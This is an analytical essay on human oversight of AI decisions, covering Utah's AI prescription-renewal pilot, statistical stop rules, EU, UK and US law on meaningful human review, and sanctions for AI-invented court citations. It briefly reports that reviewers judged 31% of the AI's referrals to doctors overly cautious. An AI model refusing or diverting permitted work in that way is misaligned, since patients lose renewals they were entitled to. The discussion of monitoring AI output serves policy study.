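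Doctronic runs an AI service that renews prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4 and that the service covers about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

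A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines. The table compares the stages.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion | If a renewal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | A doctor can stop it |
| Doctors review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | The patient may already have the medicine |
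| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | Nobody may notice unless it is in the sample or does visible harm |

Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. By contrast, Legion's thresholds, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, allow at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests and 9 in the next 1,000.

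An AI that doctors would disagree with on 3% of requests in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing the first threshold by luck. It has almost no chance of passing the second, but by then up to 1,000 prescriptions will have gone out. An AI with a long-run rate of 1% has a slightly less than even chance of passing the second threshold, so some good systems will also be held back. That is reasonable if a wrong renewal can put someone in hospital.

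The larger weakness is that doctors can agree with the AI when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of requests and the doctors catch only 14% of its errors. If they make no false overrides, they disagree with it on 0.7% of requests, and it passes both stages. A careless review therefore makes the AI look ready for delegation. To prevent this, some of the doctors should decide without seeing the AI's answer, and the state should plant a few requests that the AI should have refused, using the methods for measuring a catch rate.

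### What the doctors found

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for its suspension. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That argument no longer applies once the next stage begins, because doctors will then stop reviewing every renewal.

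Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of them thought the renewal was appropriate.

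The 97% that Doctronic has publicised is a generous count. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and questioned 9, and the second sided with the AI on about 6 of the 9. The second doctor apparently reviewed only the disputed cases. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a second doctor might also have questioned around 8 of the 91, leaving only about 83 that both accepted. The slides add that the disagreements mostly involved mild risk. All of these counts are below Legion's 98% threshold, though the two companies may define agreement differently.

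The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the reviewers judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state regards overcaution as a good sign at this stage. Tuning would save doctors' time, but it would also change the system they had tested. Approving more borderline requests would probably let through more wrong ones, so the company should review everything again for a while after such a change.

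Nonalgorithmic gives later figures, citing the public radio station KUER. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state. The company says nobody has been harmed.

Sources differ on the stages. Nonalgorithmic describes the first stage as 250 requests in each group of medicines, which may explain why the pilot was still in that stage after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. A 10% sample would leave about 900 of those patients' renewals unchecked. Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that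 Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

#### Compared with an ordinary renewal

Delegated renewals should be compared with the review patients get now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that this review is often minimal. A covering doctor may work through a queue of renewal requests with little attention to recent test results, and pharmacists in most American states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. If that is right, many ordinary renewals already get only a nominal review. However, the memo acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully doctors check them.

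It also concedes to the critics that, for chronic illness, whether a dose is still right depends on things that have changed since the last visit, such as kidney function or blood pressure, and that neither the dispensing record nor a short conversation captures them reliably. In a critique that Nonalgorithmic summarises, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* make the same objection to the system's safety rules, since an AI can't refer a patient to a doctor based on a blood test it hasn't seen.

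The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit, but not require either. It reasoned that requiring records would shut out people with no regular doctor, and that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The second reason is doubtful because Nonalgorithmic names two drugs on the list, levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, that need blood tests for safe use, and the memo itself proposes blood tests for patients on three anti-clotting drugs and a diuretic. The memo also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

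Comparing error rates misses some losses. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, notes in Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that a patient who skips the visit also misses a chance for preventive care. But easier renewals may keep people from running out of medicine, which could outweigh a small number of wrong renewals. About three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had left most of those measurements for later stages.

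Utah went further in October 2026, when it authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

### When to stop

Sampling reveals a decline more slowly than people may expect. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month with an error rate of 1%. Doctors check a random 100, recognise every error, and stop the system if they find four or more. They would stop it by mistake in about 2% of months. But if the error rate triples to 3%, they have only a 35% chance of stopping it in any given month. On average, they would take nearly three months to stop it, and about 85 wrong renewals would get through. Checking 300 a month and stopping at eight errors raises the monthly chance to about 68%.

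Stop rules should therefore include events as well as rates. One serious injury, a cluster of similar complaints or an unannounced change to the model should each bring back full review while someone investigates. A new model should start again from the first stage, because doctors tested only the old one. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement sets no error rate at which it must do so. An official who has publicly defended a pilot may find it hard to decide that a bad month justifies stopping it, and a threshold set in advance makes that decision easier.

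Stopping the AI also requires people who can take over. The firm with the leases could give its lawyers one lease in ten to do without the AI. This keeps them in practice and gives the firm unassisted decisions to compare with the AI's. But if the AI handles 1,000 leases a month and the remaining lawyers have time for 100, a month's suspension leaves 900 leases unfinished. The firm should decide in advance which leases come first and where it would find more lawyers, and it should rehearse the switch.

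Utah would face a version of this problem with patients. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", and the state's memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If the state had to stop the pilot, some patients who had come to rely on it would have no regular doctor to go back to.

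## What the law accepts as a human decision

An organisation may call its review human oversight while the law treats the result as an automated decision. Data protection laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California put extra duties on companies that automate important decisions, but a company avoids those duties if a person really decides. The EU's AI Act and several American insurance laws require a person to oversee the system or make the decision. A company whose review is only nominal can therefore lose its exemption under the data protection laws and break a duty under the others.

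Suppose a health insurer's AI proposes decisions on 400 claims a day, typically to pay 340 and refuse 60, and one clinician approves the proposals.

### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid this rule by having a person sign off on the decision.

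The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in December 2023 with its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

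Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a "determining role" and itself counted as the decision. The judges reasoned that otherwise the woman could not have got a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

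A company may still make such decisions automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. A company can use health data in automated decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

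Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the score might have been only information. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement made no difference because the banks almost always followed the score. This reading is reasonable, but the court did not examine what bank employees did with each application.

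### An approver inside the company

SCHUFA produced the score and a separate company acted on it, whereas the insurer both runs the AI and employs the clinician. Applying the judgment to the clinician is therefore an inference. The court's worry about circumvention supports that inference, since the insurer could otherwise call the AI's refusal preparation and the clinician's click the decision. But the judges tied that worry to a situation with three parties. The gap they wanted to close is also smaller here, because the insurer has both the AI and the claim and can be made to explain them.

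Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The company's reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

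The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023. Drivers had challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for suspected fraud, and Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic.

Under both the guidelines and the SCHUFA reasoning, the decisions of a clinician who follows nearly every proposal may not count as human, but her agreement rate doesn't settle the matter. Over 20 working days, the AI proposes 1,200 refusals. If 60 are wrong, and she catches 75% of those and overrides 1% of the correct ones, she overturns about 56. More than 95% of the refusals then stand, which a court might well call "almost all cases". Random overrides could produce the same rate, so an insurer with a good review would also want to show a court the share of wrong refusals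 she catches.

Later developments have left this line largely unchanged. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could have made it. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so companies would still have to work out how much a reviewer must do for a decision to count as human.

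### Oversight as a duty in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, adding a reviewer does not get a company out of the rules for high-risk systems, because those rules require one.

Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system's performance and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

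Most of this wording describes what the overseer could do. A trained clinician with an override button and permission to press it may satisfy most of it even if she has never done so. The words "effectively" and "support" are probably the best grounds for challenging a nominal review. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 72 seconds per claim, and that support includes enough time.

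McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how to meet or enforce these requirements. That was a fair complaint in November 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May and open for comment until 23 July, cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply.

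Under the draft, human involvement still "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose puts it on the high-risk list. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, sums this up as "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". A developer can claim an exemption for software that only prepares material for a person's assessment, as long as it doesn't profile people. But if the software gives a specific recommendation on the case, the draft treats it as playing a "decisive role". Software that finds the relevant rules for a benefits officer may therefore qualify, but not if it also proposes refusing the benefit.

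The draft guidelines describe good review in most detail when they discuss another exemption, which covers software that compares finished human decisions with past patterns. Such software may lead to a changed decision only after "proper" human review. The European Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review of both the software's result and what the first decision-maker considered. The software should also explain any discrepancy it flags. This would be a sensible standard for reviewing any proposal, but it applies only to that exemption, and the guidelines won't be binding even when they are final.

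The high-risk list also has gaps. It includes systems that help decide who gets essential public benefits, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private insurer's refusal of a claim seems to fit neither description, although a public health fund's refusal might fit the first.

#### When the duties begin

The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives the postponed start dates. The rules for systems on the high-risk list, including Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Under a transitional rule, systems already on the market before a cut-off date are covered only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore keep an older system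 outside the oversight rules for years by not changing its design significantly.

Under another part of the AI Act, companies that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to label it since 2 August 2026. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and someone takes editorial responsibility. *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026) says the review must be "substantive". The Act doesn't use that word, so a publisher whose editor clicks through 100 articles an hour could argue that the exemption applies, but the argument would probably be weak.

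### The United Kingdom's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

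Under the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers must play an active part and have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must weigh and interpret the recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider all the available data, and take other factors into account.

The Act also gives companies less reason to pretend that a person is deciding. For decisions that don't involve sensitive data, they no longer need one of the three grounds in the EU's Article 22. They can automate a significant decision if they tell the person affected, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A lender that relies on a nominal review could instead openly let its system decide. The insurer would find this harder because the UK kept tighter restrictions on automated decisions that use health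 data.

### American privacy and insurance laws

California's privacy regulator has the most explicit definition of human involvement. Its rules apply to technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace human decisionmaking". From January 2027, a business that uses such technology for significant decisions must notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and explain the decision on request.

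The technology falls outside the definition if a person knows how to interpret and use its output, reviews and analyses that output along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who looks only at the AI's score fails this test even if she is entitled to reject it. California's privacy law exempts much of the medical data that health insurers hold, so the test will matter more to employers and lenders than to insurers.

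Under a California law in effect since January 2025, an AI tool used by a health insurer "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is unnecessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

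Since July 2026, Arizona law has required a medical director to individually review any refusal based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits the companies that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Read strictly, "partly" could cover an automated proposal that a doctor later signs, though the law still allows software for administrative support.

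These insurance laws restrict refusals and leave insurers free to approve care automatically, which is the one-way delegation described earlier.

### Comparing the tests

The table compares the tests. The rows for EU and UK data protection law combine the legislation with the regulators' guidance.

| Law | Competence | Information | Minimum time | Authority | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
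| GDPR, Article 22 | Able to judge whether to change the decision | All relevant data | None | Can change the decision | Required |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | Can understand the system and interpret its output | None, but "necessary support" | Can override or stop the system | Implied at most by "effectively" |
| UK data protection law | Competent to go against the recommendation | All available data and other factors | None | Can go against the recommendation | Required |
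| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | None | Can make or change the decision | She must analyse the case, but need not show any effect |
| California insurance law | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Provider's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | None | Must make the decision | Required, since only she may decide |

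Authority is the easiest condition for a company to satisfy, because the company can write it into a job description. None of these laws sets a minimum review time, although time is easier for an outsider to measure than anything else in the table. A fixed number of minutes would suit some cases badly, but the laws could require a company to measure how long a proper check takes and staff the review accordingly. None of the laws that require actual influence states how to measure it.

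### Four hundred proposals a day

If the clinician works eight hours without a break, she has an average of 72 seconds for each of the 400 proposals. That is much slower than the pace reported at Cigna, where 400 would have taken eight minutes. But if a careful colleague needs six minutes to check a claim against the patient's records, the clinician can't have considered all the relevant data in 72 seconds. Her review would probably fail the guidance on Article 22 and the UK's test. It would also fail the information requirement in both Californian tests, where they apply. The result under the AI Act is less certain. If the system is on the high-risk list, the insurer can point to her licence, her training and the override button, and a regulator would have to rely on the words "effectively" and "support".

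The same clinician can review the same 400 proposals much better if she spends six minutes on each of the 60 refusals. The refusals then take six hours, which leaves two hours for the 340 payments, or about 21 seconds each. This gives her time to read what California's insurance law requires her to consider before refusing care. That law doesn't require her to review the payments.

In the EU, this arrangement solves the problem for the refusals but leaves one for the payments. A decision to pay a claim probably has a legal effect too, and it may count as solely automated if the reviewer looks at it for only 21 seconds. Because the decision uses health data, the insurer would then need the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law. It would do better to get that consent and delegate the payments openly than to keep a signature that adds nothing. Fully checking all 400 proposals would take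 40 hours of work a day, or five clinicians.

Six minutes gives the clinician a chance to find errors, but she may still accept the AI's reasoning every time. No law in the table requires the insurer to test her with planted errors, but the results would be much better evidence than her training certificate of whether she actually influences the decisions.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

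Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes the best-known case against relying on human oversight rules. Green surveyed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. He found that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the research he reviewed suggested they usually can't.

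Green argues that the rules then do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm because an official will check its output, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his charge that oversight policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". They extend it to the GDPR, which gives people extra rights only when a decision that affects them is made "solely" by a machine. If a company adds a person who does little, the people affected may not learn how the decision was made.

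The argument is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. It is weaker against California's privacy rules, which specify what the person must review, and against the AI Act, under which having a reviewer doesn't exempt a system from accuracy or risk management requirements. Green's survey also covers governments, and much of the evidence comes from older tools such as risk scores. The coding testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that his doubts apply to newer systems too. But reviewers in other experiments caught far more errors when they could check the AI's argument against a source.

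One reply is that the law should set a standard for how well human review works and test whether organisations meet it. Green's remedy does part of this. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that two EU advisory groups, on science and ethics, called in November 2026 for independent capacity to evaluate AI models and for stronger testing and oversight of high-risk uses. But a regulator that tests only the model could approve an accurate system without finding out what its human reviewers miss.

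Planted errors and blind re-decisions make it practical to test reviewers. A regulator could require an insurer to report its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate each year, with the uncertainty in each, and to fix or openly replace a review that did more harm than good. This would answer much of Green's objection for decisions that have a right answer, but little of it for judgement calls. It also can't show whether an agency should be using an algorithm for a given purpose at all.

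In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) proposes a theory that professionals oversee AI well partly because of their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. For example, a clinician who used to ask a colleague about a difficult claim may stop asking once the AI gives a confident answer. Banks doesn't measure this effect, but the theory suggests that testing a clinician alone could miss a cause of her errors.

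Much now depends on the technical standards for the AI Act, because a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. If the standard on human oversight is just a checklist of training, screens and stop buttons, an organisation with a nominal review could be presumed to comply, much as Green feared. An override button alone won't be enough if the standard requires developers to test whether people using the system catch its errors.

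## Who answers when an approved proposal is wrong

An organisation can follow every rule on human oversight and still approve a proposal that harms someone. Professions have long held that whoever signs a piece of work answers for all of it, including the parts someone else drafted. An engineer who stamps drawings, for example, answers for the junior engineer's calculations. Answering can mean explaining the decision, taking the blame, accepting a punishment or paying for the damage, and different people may do each.

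### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have applied the rule most visibly to lawyers whose filings cite cases that an AI made up. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the result without checking it. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to notify their client and every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

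The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) took the same position in England in a judgment on two cases. In one, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), a solicitor and a paralegal had instructed a barrister who relied on fake case law. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check that research. It decided against contempt proceedings, but New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties.

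The Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, explained the rule more fully in *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026). A California firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write the legal arguments in its immigration cases. Mike Singh Sethi signed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, and William Rounds argued the appeal. They told the court that the firm had banned AI and that they had not suspected anyone was using it. They also admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" in the drafts they review, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession".

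The judges held that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it makes no difference whether the error came from an AI, an employee or the lawyer. By signing, Sethi attested that he had reviewed the brief and the authorities it cited, whatever tools his staff had used. The court punished him for what he signed even though his clients won their appeal and the government's lawyers had not pointed out the invented cases.

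Much of the penalty was for what the two lawyers said afterwards. Sethi told the court that the fake citations were typing errors, and Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding it was possible. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that each had to pay $2,500 and was barred from practising in that court for six months. The Board of Immigration Appeals, in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), barred Sethi from appearing in the immigration courts for the same six months.

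#### Supervisors who never used the tool

In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the Northern District of California fined Lenden Webb, a lawyer who had neither used the AI tool nor read the brief. Webb owned a small firm, and his associate Katherine Cervantes had filed the brief, which contained one invented case and also had his name on it. Webb told the court that he had trained Cervantes and worked with her for seven years, and he called the mistake an isolated event. The judge answered that a single bad act is still a bad act. He fined Webb $1,001, barred the firm from paying the fine, and ordered him to take four hours of training, half of it on supervising junior staff.

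The court had already sanctioned Cervantes, so holding the supervisor responsible did not excuse the associate. A firm's AI policy doesn't necessarily protect a supervisor. The order in Webb's case describes an earlier case in which a judge publicly reprimanded a partner at a large firm and removed him from the case, even though the firm had AI training and an AI policy.

Courts take circumstances into account when setting penalties. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the conduct rules but the judge fined only two. The third took responsibility for the filing but said he had received it at the last minute, and the lack of time may be why he was not fined.

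#### More cases and heavier penalties

Some recent penalties go well beyond a fine:

- In June 2026 a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case because both sides had cited invented authorities, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.
- A New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
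- A British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to check AI-assisted submissions (Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*).
- On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases. When a federal court asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)). She had also neglected clients, so the invented cases alone might have cost her less.

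The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal data vendor, found 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. About a fifth of the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction. Where the record gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

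American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026, so well-publicised sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. The sanctions may still have reduced the share of AI-assisted filings that contain them, because far more lawyers now use AI and nobody knows how many of these filings are free of invented cases.

An invented case is also an easy test of the rule, because anyone can look up a citation in a few minutes and no competent lawyer would defend one that doesn't exist. The Ninth Circuit warned that subtler errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, may do more damage in the long run because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them.

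### A report without a personal signature

Consultants often sell advice under the firm's name, so a client may have no individual signature to rely on. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to a government department on the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that its staff had used a language model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

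The refund settled who paid but not who should have checked the references. The public never learned which consultant had approved them or how long that person had to check them. A partial refund is also a weak penalty for poor checking, since a firm loses only part of its fee, and only on the few reports where an outsider looks up the footnotes.

### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

A lawyer can break the rules on court filings without harming anyone, but a negligence claim requires harm. A patient who sues her doctor generally has to show that he owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and injured her as a result. A doctor who follows bad AI advice is not negligent if a reasonably competent doctor would have done the same with the same scan and history. If he approves good advice without reading it, he has been careless, but the patient has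 no injury to sue over.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the combinations of good and bad advice that a doctor might follow or reject. They concluded that doctors were legally safest if they provided standard care whatever the AI recommended. This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, even where its unusual advice is better. The standard can also change, because once most radiologists consult an AI, one who ignores it may look careless.

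Doctors commonly follow wrong advice, which complicates the comparison with a competent colleague. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A doctor could therefore argue that her mistake was normal, but courts can find a common practice unreasonable.

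#### What mock jurors decide

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how the AI's answer affects blame. They had 1,334 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and what it had found. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

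| | No AI | AI missed it too | AI flagged it | AI flagged it, and jurors knew how often its flags are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% | 49% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% | 73% |

When a radiologist missed a disease, study participants judged her much more harshly if she had overruled an AI that detected it than if the AI had missed it too. In the second case, they judged her about as they would have if she had worked without AI.

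Suppose a radiologist believes that an AI's flag is a false alarm. If she reports it anyway, the patient may need another scan, but a lawsuit is unlikely. If she rejects it and turns out to be wrong, the flag becomes evidence against her. This gives her a reason to report flags she doesn't believe, so her patients have more unnecessary tests. The last column suggests that telling jurors about the AI's false alarms would partly remedy this in the brain bleed case. For lung cancer, the drop from 79% to 73% could be due to chance.

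In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Accepting the advice also reduced the doctor's risk of liability here, but only when the AI recommended standard care. When it recommended departing from standard care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way.

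Participants in these experiments read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. The patient was actually ill in every version of the radiology cases, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery. But a doctor could still be wary of overruling a machine on the record without knowing exactly what a jury would decide.

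### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming the operator's "error" protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

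One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They had little practice at this because automation usually did the flying. They made serious mistakes, but accounts that blamed only the pilots left out how design and training had made those mistakes more likely.

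One argument for holding professionals responsible is that they choose to sign. They are licensed and paid partly because they accept responsibility, and they can refuse to approve what they haven't checked. The order in *Hill v. Workday* describes the duty to check court papers as one that a lawyer cannot delegate to another lawyer or to technology.

This reply is convincing in the court cases. Sethi could have opened the cited cases or put a licensed lawyer in charge of doing so. The blame also moved upwards, from the unlicensed graduates who wrote the briefs to the lawyer who signed them, the reverse of what Elish describes. However, Sethi and Webb ran their own firms, controlled the workload and kept the profits, so a court did not need to distinguish the person who signed from the person who arranged the work.

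The clinician with 400 claims a day is in a weaker position. She can refuse to sign, but the insurer may replace her with someone who will. She should answer for signing decisions she hasn't read and for keeping quiet about it. But she did not set her caseload, and if the insurer treats a wrongly denied claim as her personal failure, she is a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. Others can also have a duty here, even though she cannot delegate hers.

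### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person gets the blame, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. He reasoned that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it, at least to some degree. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control, so nobody is responsible when that behavior does harm. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* reports a recent version of this worry, that heavy use of AI agents in science leaves no one clearly responsible for fabricated or biased results.

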